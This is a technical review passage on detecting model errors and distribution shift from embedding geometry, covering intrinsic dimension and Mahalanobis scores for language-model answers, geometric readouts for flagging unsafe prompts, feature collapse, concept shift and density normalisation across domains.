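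They also found that the dimension of the embeddings often has two peaks, one in the middle layers and a second, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the first reflects meaning, while the second reflects the exact words as the model prepares its next token. A rule that picks the highest peak, such as Yin and colleagues', could therefore choose too late a layer in such a model.

Their rule selects the layer where the dimension first peaks, unless the dimension soon starts rising steadily to a higher value. It found the best layer or one nearly as good, and outperformed the other criteria they tried. The dimension here describes a whole dataset at each layer. The rule only determines which layer's embeddings to use, and the trained classifier does the detecting.

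The last token's embedding is unreliable when the model keeps generating text after it has answered, because the embedding partly reflects the extra text. For example, the model might answer "James Coburn" and then repeat itself or begin another question. Using the embedding at the end of the first sentence consistently improved detection, both for these signals and for other methods. The token that completes the answer may work even better, but finding it requires knowing the correct answer or using another model to locate it.

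### How close are the tokens to those in good answers?

Other researchers have adapted the Mahalanobis distance to text, often for selective generation, in which the system returns an answer only if its score is acceptable. Ren and co-authors (2023) proposed a relative version for this setting. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes their score as the distance to the centre of the task's training data minus the distance to the centre of a large, general collection of text.

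According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, distances of this kind detect out-of-distribution text well, but in selective generation they had done much worse than trivial baselines. Those earlier methods usually averaged all of an answer's token embeddings into one vector before measuring the distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead measure each token first:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of training questions, and keep the tokens from answers whose quality exceeds a threshold.
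2. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance of those tokens' embeddings.
3. For a new answer, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer, and average over the tokens to get one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten, and use a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from them.

Because the reference set contains only good answers, much as in Shin and Kim's method for images, the distance no longer measures unfamiliarity alone.

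Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets that cover summaries, mathematics and several kinds of questions. They report substantial improvements over existing methods. Their baselines include the probability the model assigned to its whole answer and perplexity, which adjusts this probability for length.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the distances. The regression learns from answers labelled for quality, while the two probability baselines use no labels. One version of the method also includes the answer's probability as an input. A fairer test would train the same regression on probabilities alone and then add the distances.

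Averaging can also hide a short error. If 19 tokens have a distance of 1 and the twentieth, a wrong name, has a distance of 5, the average is only 1.2. Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims in longer texts, so each average covered fewer tokens.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also uses the distance to tokens from incorrect predictions, much as the trust score compares the predicted class with the other classes. It then combines both distances with the model's confidence.

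*D-Score* (2026) computes a spectral measure from the singular values of a single text's token embeddings at one layer. The idea is that when a text contains an unsupported claim, the model may have to represent both the claim and its own uncertainty about it. Unlike the participation ratio of a neighbourhood, this measure needs no reference set.

### Recognising unsafe prompts

For harmful requests, a monitor can compare a prompt with labelled examples of both kinds. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, did this with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, from about 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took the last prompt token's embedding at every layer and applied three readouts, which are ways of turning an embedding into a score:

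- The centroid readout compares the distances to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt.
- The local-neighbourhood readout compares the mean cosine distances to the eight nearest safe prompts and the eight nearest unsafe ones.
- The linear readout measures which side of a trained boundary the prompt is on, and how far from it.

A final classifier combines summaries of these scores across the layers. Sim and Park trained and tested it on seven safety benchmarks, then repeated the test, leaving one benchmark out of training each time. They had designated BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard in advance. The first three columns of numbers show AUROC, and the last shows the share of unsafe prompts caught when 5% of safe prompts are wrongly flagged.

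| Readout | All seven, in training | Hard three, in training | Hard three, left out | Caught, hard three left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Local neighbourhood | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The centroid was the weakest readout on familiar benchmarks but the most stable on new ones. Its AUROC stayed almost the same when the hard benchmarks were excluded from training, while the local neighbourhood lost about 0.07 and the linear readout about 0.06. A likely reason is that the eight nearest prompts share details of wording and format with the new prompt, and these details relate to safety differently in each benchmark. The centroid averages over thousands of prompts, which removes many of these details.

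Class averages do not always outperform other methods. Across all seven left-out benchmarks, the centroid and the local neighbourhood both scored 0.874, slightly below the linear readout at 0.882. A related method, which scores prompts along the line between the two class averages, beat a multi-layer linear method on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799) but did worse on BeaverTails (0.733 against 0.767). Even the centroid missed more than 60% of the unsafe prompts in the hard test at that false-alarm rate.

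On familiar benchmarks, the full method, which combines layers, caught 75% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 69% for the best single layer. Almost all of the useful information came from how far a prompt lay on the safe or unsafe side and how consistently it stayed there across layers. Changes from one layer to the next added very little.

These readouts need labelled safe and unsafe prompts, so the results are not evidence about kNN distance computed without labels. The readouts also distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, which is different from predicting whether the answer would be true.

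### Length, topic and format

Suppose a model gives 200 short answers, of which 10% are wrong, and 200 long ones, of which 50% are wrong. A score based only on whether an answer is long would have an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting errors, about the same as the averages for LID on Llama-2. Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.5. A test of LID therefore has to rule out length as the cause of its results, though this example doesn't show that it is.

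Answer length can also affect the labels. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.5. In the usual version of this score, "The lead role was played by James Coburn" gets 0.4 against the reference "James Coburn", so a correct answer would count as wrong because it is a full sentence. LID still performed best on the two datasets where they also judged correctness by meaning, so this labelling problem is less likely to explain their result.

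Topic and format change the dimension as well. In Yin and colleagues' check of their estimators, correct TriviaQA answers had an estimated dimension of 8.7 and wrong ones 12.0. For CoQA, the values were 14.0 and 16.1. A threshold of 10, chosen on TriviaQA, would flag a typical correct answer on CoQA. Per-dataset AUROCs don't reveal this problem because they only compare answers within the same dataset.

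The choice of reference answers affects the ranking less. When Yin and colleagues took the neighbours from a different dataset, the AUROC changed by −0.039 to +0.017.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2026) studied a different quantity, the dimension of the cloud formed by one text's token embeddings. Scientific texts averaged about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays and fiction 9 to 10.5. When a language model rewrote 40 texts in more personal or conversational styles, keeping the content similar, their average dimension rose. Because the score varies with genre and style, a falsehood detector based on it might flag a true story and accept a false abstract.

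Pedashenko and colleagues also left out texts shorter than 150 tokens because estimates for them varied too much. Many answers to factual questions have fewer than ten tokens, so measures based on a single text's token cloud suit them poorly. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing one token per answer across many answers.

The best control is to sample several answers to the same question and test whether the score ranks the wrong ones as more suspect. This keeps the topic, prompt format and question difficulty fixed. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, which would allow this comparison. Answers to one question can still differ in length, so the test should compare answers of similar length or adjust for length statistically.

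When only one answer per question is available, a researcher can check whether adding the geometric score to length, topic, prompt format and the answer's probability predicts errors better. Holding out a whole dataset or prompt format, as Sim and Park did with benchmarks, also tests whether the score depends on features that won't be present later.

Comparing an answer with an edited version is a more direct check. Replacing "James Coburn" with "James Garner" makes the answer false but leaves its length and format nearly the same, so a useful score should rise. Putting the correct name in a full sentence should leave the score nearly unchanged.

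If the data contain several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must go into the same set, either reference or test. Otherwise, the nearest neighbours of a test answer will often be other answers to the same question, and the score will partly measure how consistently the model answers it. Consistency may be a useful signal, but the reference set would contain no answers to a new question.

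## Shifts that lower accuracy without moving the scores

Replacing "James Coburn" with "James Garner" tests whether a score rises when one answer becomes false. A score can fail the same test on a whole stream of data, when accuracy falls but the distances don't change. This happens when the encoder discards the feature that changed, when the correct answers change but the inputs do not, or when the model is wrong in a region full of training data.

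### The encoder discards what changed

Suppose a classifier learns to tell lemons from limes using two numbers, colour and fuzziness. The lemons are at (2, 0) and the limes at (−2, 0). Only colour separates the classes, so training may produce an encoder that keeps only colour. That encoder maps a tennis ball at (2, 5) to 2, the same embedding as the lemons, even though the ball is 5 units from the nearest lemon in the original measurements. Its kNN distance is therefore zero, and the classifier labels it a lemon.

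*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this effect feature collapse. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Class Subspace* why ordinary training encourages it. Training usually penalises large weights. In a linear model, a weight on a feature unrelated to the label raises the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution gives that feature no weight. A shift in that feature alone then leaves the embedding unchanged.

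An unchanged embedding also means an unchanged prediction. A frosted lemon at (2, 5) has the same embedding as the tennis ball, and the classifier correctly labels it a lemon, so a detector that misses it has missed a shift but not an error. Complete collapse therefore causes errors only when the correct label also changes, as it does for a new class.

In real networks the collapse is usually partial. Yang and colleagues trained networks on eight image collections, each from a single domain such as tissue slides, satellite images or food. For six of the eight collections, the full set of 2,048-coordinate embeddings had an effective rank between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. They tested the detectors on images from other domains and on classes held out from training. The table shows the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones,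 which reverses the usual definition of FPR95.

| Encoder and score | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, kNN | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with contrastive training, kNN | 44.4% | 64.7% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on the collection, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 left unchanged, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Contrastive training greatly improved the kNN distance in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but here it made the distance worse at detecting other domains. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose classes vary much more in appearance, so the results may not carry over to a model that processes only tissue slides.

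Yang and colleagues prove that the kNN distance cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well if the two look alike in the main directions of variation and both vary little in the others. Their networks still retained information that could help tell the two apart, since unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones outside the main directions in 38 of 40 data splits. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions more weight than the kNN distance does, which may be why it did better on other domains.

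An encoder or model that responds too weakly to a change can hide a large error. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) gives a formal condition for models that predict the next state after a control command, where the monitor scores the predicted state. Let the command differ by d from one that the model handles well. The true state moves by at least m·d, the predicted state by at most L·d, and the score by at most K times as much as the predicted state. If the error at the familiar command is ε, then

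error ≥ (m − L) d − ε, while the score rises by at most K L d

With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, a command that differs from a familiar one by 5 produces an error of at least 4.4 but raises the score by at most 0.5. If the familiar command scored 0.5 below the threshold, the monitor accepts the prediction.

### The right answers change

Under concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. Suppose a lender's model predicts that a certain group of applicants will repay, and 90% of them do. After a recession, applicants with the same incomes and debts apply, but only 60% repay. The model's accuracy on this group falls from 90% to 60%, but the embeddings don't change.

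A kNN distance depends only on the input, the encoder and the reference set. If the encoder and reference set stay fixed and the inputs keep the same distribution, so do the distances. The same is true of LID, participation ratio, spectral entropy and the classifier's confidence. It is true even if the encoder preserves every detail of the input, so a better encoder cannot make these scores detect the shift. Scores that use the neighbours' labels, such as the trust score, can even indicate that a wrong prediction is reliable, because the stored labels are out of date in the same way as the model.

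In practice, the inputs often change as well. A recession may bring in different applicants, and their nearest-neighbour distances may be higher. The size of that increase depends on how unusual the applicants are, so it doesn't measure how far repayment rates have fallen.

Sometimes a variable missing from the input explains the change. The news sorter's labels depend on the newspaper's city, so adding the city to the input could reveal a move from Lyon to Toronto. But if every training article came from Lyon, the city would not help predict the labels, and the encoder might discard it for the same reason it discarded fuzziness. Monitoring the city directly would be safer.

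Otherwise the operator needs new labels. If true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 200 randomly chosen recent cases has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, small enough to reveal a fall to 80%. Labels often arrive late, though. A lender may wait months to learn whether a loan has gone bad.

### Wrong answers in dense regions

Some inputs have many close neighbours because the classes overlap. Ambiguous digits in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment had about the same density as clear ones. A shift can therefore lower accuracy by making ambiguous inputs more common. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of clear digits and 50% of ambiguous ones. If the share of ambiguous digits rises from 5% to 30%, accuracy falls from 96.6% to 84.3%, but the mean kNN distance may hardly change. Confidence should fall in this case, so it is worth monitoring alongside distance.

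Confidence is less helpful when the model has learned a misleading cue. Suppose 95% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. On a farm where half of each species stands on grass and half on sand, its accuracy falls to 50%.

A photo of a cow on sand is embedded among the camels, where it has many close neighbours and probably gets a high-confidence prediction. If the embedding contains only the background, and cows and camels are equally common in both places, the distribution of every score stays exactly the same. The neighbours' labels don't help either, because nearly all of them are "camel".

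Here the encoder has discarded the animal's shape, so the example also involves feature collapse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) link feature collapse to spurious cues in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, noting that a network may discard much of its input because such a cue works well on the training data. But preserving the shape in the embedding may not be enough. If the classifier still relies on the background, the 5% of training cows that stood on sand could give the new cow close neighbours while the classifier continues to call it a camel.

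### Is distance the wrong quantity?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures result from a flaw in the method itself. A feature-based OOD detector should determine whether an input came from another distribution, but it measures whether the input's embedding is far from the training embeddings. Nothing in supervised training ensures that the two agree, because it rewards only features that separate the known classes.

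The dog that their three-class network treated as a cat shows how an embedding may lack the information needed to flag an input. They also tested the case where the embedding has this information but the distance includes too many irrelevant features. For four ImageNet models, they used both ID and OOD embeddings to find the main directions of variation, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

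This choice isn't possible in practice, because it requires examples of the OOD inputs. The best directions also differed between collections. For one vision transformer, the directions that helped detect new object classes made textures and plants harder to detect.

Larger encoders reduced both problems slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD examples fell short of a perfect AUROC by more than 5 percentage points on new object classes. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to embeddings that no detector could separate. As with their smaller models, though, a non-linear classifier might do better.

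Combining distance with confidence helped on some datasets but not others. Adding an "other" class during training worked only for objects similar to the examples in that class. For example, a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

An operator could reply that a detector doesn't have to measure the right quantity, so long as its score rises when the model is likely to be wrong. Some evidence supports this. Rejecting distant molecules lowered the mean error in Janet and colleagues' tests, and distance in a DINOv2 space helped find misclassified ImageNet-V2 images, although it barely separated that collection from ImageNet.

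The reply also exposes a weakness in the argument. Li and colleagues mostly judge detectors by whether they recognise inputs from another distribution, but an operator may not care about an unusual image that the classifier gets right. They also recommend aiming for models that handle mild shifts rather than models that only flag them. The classifier cannot correctly label an input from a new class, however, so every such input the detector misses is an undetected error.

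The reply is weakest for untested shifts. An operator can measure the correlation between distance and errors only on data already collected, and the experiment with selected directions suggests that the correlation may not hold for the next kind of input. Distance can therefore be a useful warning under shifts where it has been tested against errors, but under other shifts a small distance is weak evidence that a prediction is safe.

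This also affects the choice of detector. Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors on OOD detection did not show which was best at detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites more recent studies that found OOD methods generally suboptimal for detecting errors.

Poor detection results can come from errors in the test data rather than limits of the embeddings. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the model's training classes as OOD. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check the test data before attributing the result to the encoder.

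### Training the encoder to preserve distances

One remedy for collapse is to constrain the encoder so that different inputs keep different embeddings. If d_in is the distance between two inputs and d_emb the distance between their embeddings, the constraint is

a · d_in ≤ d_emb ≤ b · d_in

with a greater than zero. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains the two sides. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps the embedding smooth, which helps the model generalise. With a = 0.2, the tennis ball's embedding would be at least 1 unit from the lemon's.

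Three methods use this idea in different ways:

- DUQ, the method that Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed, gives each class a centre and uses the distance to the nearest centre as the uncertainty. During training, a penalty on the gradient discourages the network from responding too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input.
- SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch its input and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that both parts are necessary, because a Gaussian process cannot detect a difference that the earlier layers have removed.
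- DDU, from Mukhoti and colleagues, limits the layers in the same way but keeps the ordinary classifier. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and uses the density of the embedding as the score.

SNGP and DDU limit the stretching with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights based on the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector. The method relies on residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most c for each unit of change in the input, with c below 1, two inputs 1 unit apart are between 1 − c and 1 + c apart after the layer.

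This guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, the lower bound after 16 layers is 0.5^16, or about 0.000015. Real networks may stay far above this bound, but the bound alone would allow distances to shrink almost to zero. A 512-dimensional embedding also cannot preserve distances in every direction of the input space, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

Input distance is a poor measure of how much the content of two inputs differs. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values without changing what it shows, while adding a small but important object may change only a few. Postels and colleagues suggest that this is why stronger constraints did not reliably improve the scores in their tests.

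The methods can still detect unfamiliar images well. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.913. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.944 and 0.894 for softmax entropy from an ordinary network, and 0.937 and 0.859 for DUQ. DDU's density also separated digits from clothing in a constrained residual network, but digits and clothing overlapped in two older, unconstrained designs. The networks differed in architecture as well as constraint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the constraint.

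DUQ was hard to train on larger problems. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports similar difficulties on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which it attributes to the gradient penalty. In that paper, DUQ did train after a switch to spectral normalisation and a careful choice of settings.

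### Does the score still rank errors under corruption?

Postels and colleagues tested whether such methods remain useful as images gradually degrade. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five strengths. They also trained segmentation models on simulated street scenes at midday and tested them with a progressively lower sun and heavier rain.

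They use "calibration" to mean how well each score separates right from wrong predictions. The usual meaning, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, does not apply to most of these methods because they do not produce probabilities. The table gives the AUROC over all strengths, including the unaltered images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
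| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was much worse than softmax entropy in every test. In the driving scenes it was slightly worse than chance, so misclassified pixels tended to look more familiar than correctly classified ones. Postels and colleagues conclude that operators who need well-calibrated uncertainty should not rely only on distances or densities in embedding space. SNGP did better, probably because its score comes from its predictions. Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as consistently better than softmax entropy, but the two were practically equal in the driving test.

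The test is somewhat unfair to DDU as a complete method, because Mukhoti and colleagues intended density to measure unfamiliarity and softmax entropy to measure ambiguity, and Postels and colleagues scored only the density. The result is still directly relevant to anyone who uses a density or kNN distance alone. Preventing collapse keeps more information in the embedding, but much of it may be unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

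These methods remain in use. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still rates SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, and *probly* (2026) presents software for uncertainty-aware machine learning that includes DUQ and DDU. Neither paper overturns the finding about density and errors.

### A second encoder or several layers

Monitoring inputs with a separate general-purpose encoder avoids depending on the features the classifier retains. In the tests on single-domain images, an unchanged DINOv2 model detected images from other domains almost perfectly, while wrongly flagging 1.1% of familiar images. Fine-tuning the same model on the collection raised that false-alarm rate to 22.3%. An operator who fine-tunes a general encoder should therefore consider keeping an unmodified copy for monitoring.

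The unchanged model did badly on held-out classes, wrongly flagging 81.2% of familiar images. An encoder that was not trained to tell tissues apart may give two tissue types similar embeddings. A separate encoder can also cause false alarms by encoding differences that do not affect the classifier.

Yang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both by also training the classifier to predict the part of the DINOv2 embedding that does not separate the classes. The kNN distance's false-alarm rate fell from 35.0% to 22.7% on other domains, but only from 70.3% to 68.4% on held-out classes. They describe detecting new classes within a domain as largely unsolved.

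Using several layers may also help, because an early layer may retain a feature that later layers discard. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some hidden layers can outperform the final one, depending on whether the shift changes the classes or only the appearance. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that single intermediate layers gave at best small and inconsistent improvements over the last layer, but combining layers consistently lowered false positives for CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. The operator would have to test the combination on the relevant shift. If only the right answers change and the inputs do not, neither extra layers nor a second encoder can reveal the shift.

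### Plotting accuracy and score together

To find out whether a score misses a harmful shift, the operator can make the shift stronger in steps and measure accuracy at each one. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used a similar approach to compare accuracy and calibration under shift for many methods. For a distance score, the procedure is:

1. Take labelled images that are in neither the training data nor the reference set.
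2. Apply the change, such as blur or darkness, at increasing strengths.
3. At each strength, record the accuracy, the mean score and the share of images above the existing threshold.
4. Plot all three against the strength of the change.

The invented example below compares kNN distances from two encoders, A and B, used to monitor the same classifier. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold accepts 95% of unaltered images.

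| Strength | Accuracy | Mean score, A | Flagged, A | Mean score, B | Flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.40 | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.44 | 11% | 0.40 | 5% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.50 | 26% | 0.41 | 6% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.56 | 48% | 0.41 | 6% |

Accuracy falls by 32 percentage points while B flags only one more image in a hundred. With 1,000 images at each strength, a statistical test would probably find B's small increase significant, so the plot should show the share of flagged images as well as the mean.

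A's rising curve shows that it can flag the batch, but not that it can identify which predictions are wrong. If the blur moves every embedding by the same amount, the distances rise together for right and wrong predictions. The operator should therefore also compute the AUROC for errors separately at each blur strength. An AUROC over all strengths can be high merely because blurrier images have higher scores and more errors.

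The same plot can test any conversion from scores to probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues found that the usual methods for recalibrating confidence were inadequate under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the same problem in newer image models. For one of them, EVA, a standard correction increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth.

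Altering images cannot reproduce every harmful shift. To test a misleading cue, the operator can instead increase the share of cows on sand, and to test new classes, the share of tennis balls among the lemons. For concept shift, the operator has to plot accuracy against time, using newly labelled cases from each month.

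## Harmless shifts that raise the scores, and what can be corrected

The opposite problem occurs when the scores rise but accuracy does not fall. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. The new images are slightly brighter, and the model classifies them as accurately as before, but every embedding moves a little further from the reference set. If the kNN distances of familiar images are distributed as in the last example, the threshold is about 0.56, and an average increase of 0.20 raises the share of flagged images from 5% to 64%. A new microphone can have the same effect on recordings, as can an unfamiliar writing style on text.

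These flags are false alarms for an operator who wants to catch errors. But some OOD benchmarks would count every flag as a success, because the new images come from a different distribution.

### Counting altered images as familiar

Standard benchmarks can't reveal this problem, because their in-distribution images are unaltered. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced tests that also count altered images of known classes as in-distribution. Detectors that were nearly perfect on the usual tests did much worse on these. The paper also tested a score based on statistics from the network's early layers, designed to detect changes in appearance. This score alone was nearly perfect on the usual test with handwritten digits, so success on that test is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

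Zhang and colleagues built full-spectrum versions of their ImageNet tests by adding 10,000 corrupted images, the restyled images of ImageNet-R, and the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2 to the ordinary test images. They left the OOD collections unchanged. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists full-spectrum results for each collection, and the table compares their averages with the standard AUROCs.

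| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 0.711 | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.760 |
| Confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.605 | 0.957 | 0.867 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.460 | 0.743 | 0.670 |

The kNN distance is only about as good as chance at distinguishing near-OOD images from images of known classes. On SSB-hard its AUROC is 0.438, so a photograph of a new object is more likely than not to lie closer to the reference set than an image of a known class. The exception is Textures, where the AUROC is 0.903.

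These drops overstate how many harmless images a monitor would flag. The network classifies 76% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 54% once the altered ones are included. A flag is useful if the network mistakes a blurred dog for a wolf, but the full-spectrum benchmark counts that flag as an error.

A more relevant test counts an image as acceptable only if the classifier labels it correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) used this definition alongside the usual one to study nine detectors, including the kNN distance. They also collected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet's parent collection, so that the new images would look as much like ImageNet's as possible.

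Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate encoder to match groups of images of new objects with groups from ImageNet-R that were equally far from ImageNet. The newer detectors responded more strongly to known objects in an unusual style than to new objects. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but moved the image almost 40% down the rankings of two detectors. They also found that newer detectors scored better on older benchmarks mainly because they accepted familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which helps detect new classes but not errors.

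Training can make the scores less sensitive to appearance. AugMix trains a classifier on randomly altered copies of its training images. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, another score computed from embeddings, from 0.612 to 0.697. Accuracy on the mixed test images also rose, from 54.4% to 57.5%.

### Which shifted inputs should the monitor flag?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks to give the same prediction when an object moves or the lighting changes. Using changes in those predictions to detect covariate shift works against this aim.

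*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts do make predictions unreliable. Covariate shifts range from mild corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and there is no agreed boundary between the two. Neither a little extra noise nor a metal plate over the lung changes the correct diagnosis for an X-ray, but the model can be expected to read only the noisy image.

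*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three ways that researchers label shifted inputs: all as ID, all as OOD, or according to whether the model classifies them correctly. The third is suited to flagging unreliable predictions.

The choice of encoder affects which shifts raise the score. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv2 was best at detecting new classes but barely detected image corruption, while CLIP was best at detecting a change of domain. These results come from density models fitted to the embeddings, so kNN distances may behave somewhat differently. If noise barely changes an encoder's embeddings, a noisier camera will cause few false alarms, but the score will also miss noise strong enough to make the classifier fail.

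Corrupting familiar images in steps, as in the earlier test of two encoders, reveals this sensitivity before deployment. In the paper, a similar measurement ranked six models in the same order as their ability to detect corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This is unsurprising because both measure the response to corruption, but it shows that the check doesn't need a set of OOD images.

### Two domains of unequal size

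Inputs from a domain can also score high because the reference set contains few examples of that domain. Wilkinghoff and Tan studied this with recordings of industrial machines. For each machine, the reference set has 990 normal recordings from one set of conditions, the source domain, and 10 from another, the target domain. Half of the test recordings come from each domain, and the detector isn't given the domain labels.

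Let z be the logarithm of a normal recording's kNN distance, and let λ be the share of recordings from the source domain. If the scores have means μ_S and μ_T and variances σ_S² and σ_T² in the two domains, the total variance is

Var(z) = λ σ_S² + (1 − λ) σ_T² + λ(1 − λ)(μ_S − μ_T)²

The first two terms describe variation within each domain, and the third describes the mismatch between them. Distance varies with density to the power −1/m, where m is the dimension. If the domains differ only in density, and the target is 99 times less dense, then at dimension 10 the target distances are 99^(1/10) = 1.58 times as long, and the mean log distance differs by 0.46.

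This mismatch is easy to overlook in the reference data. With λ = 0.99, it adds 0.0099 × 0.46² ≈ 0.002 to the variance, about an eighth of what chance adds for a single nearest neighbour. In the balanced test, where λ = 0.5, it adds 0.053, about three times as much as chance.

If each domain fills its own region evenly and the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, a single threshold that flags 5% of normal source recordings would flag 97% of normal target recordings. In the source domain, a ball whose radius equals the threshold is empty 5% of the time, so it must contain three reference points on average. The same ball in the target domain contains an average of 3/99 = 0.03 points and is empty 97% of the time. Real domains overlap and vary in density, so the actual share of target recordings flagged should be lower.

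### Dividing by the local spacing

Local density normalisation corrects for this by dividing each distance by the typical spacing around it. Suppose normal recordings are typically 0.10 from their nearest neighbour in the source domain and 0.158 in the target domain. Without normalisation, a faulty source recording at 0.158 gets the same score as a typical normal target recording. With it, the faulty recording scores 1.58 and the normal one scores 1.

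Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, define the score as follows:

1. For each reference point y, add up the distances to its K nearest neighbours in the reference set, and store the sum.
2. For a new input x, divide its distance to each y by the sum stored for that y.
3. Take the smallest result as the score.

The first step happens once, so the method adds almost no work when a new input arrives.

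The idea comes from the local outlier factor, an older score that compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated. The local outlier factor selects the neighbours by ordinary distance before it corrects for density, which can favour the denser domain. Suppose an input is 0.20 from a reference point in a dense group with spacing 0.05, and 0.22 from one in a sparse group with spacing 0.20. Choosing the nearest point first and then dividing its distance by the spacing gives a ratio of 4. The method instead divides both distances by their group's spacing first, then keeps the smaller ratio, which is 1.1.

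To see which term cancels, write the log distance to the k-th neighbour and the log of the local K-th-neighbour distance using the density formula, then subtract. If the density ρ and the dimension m are the same in both places, the term −(1/m) log(nρV_m) appears in both and disappears:

log(ratio) ≈ (1/m)(log k − log K) + (1/m)(log U − log U′)

U and U′ are the random factors for the two distances. The density no longer appears, but the dimension m remains in both terms. With k = 1 and K = 2, the typical ratio is about 0.87 in five dimensions and 0.97 in twenty. Random variation in the log ratio is also four times as large in five dimensions as in twenty. A single threshold can therefore still give different false-alarm rates in domains that differ in local dimension.

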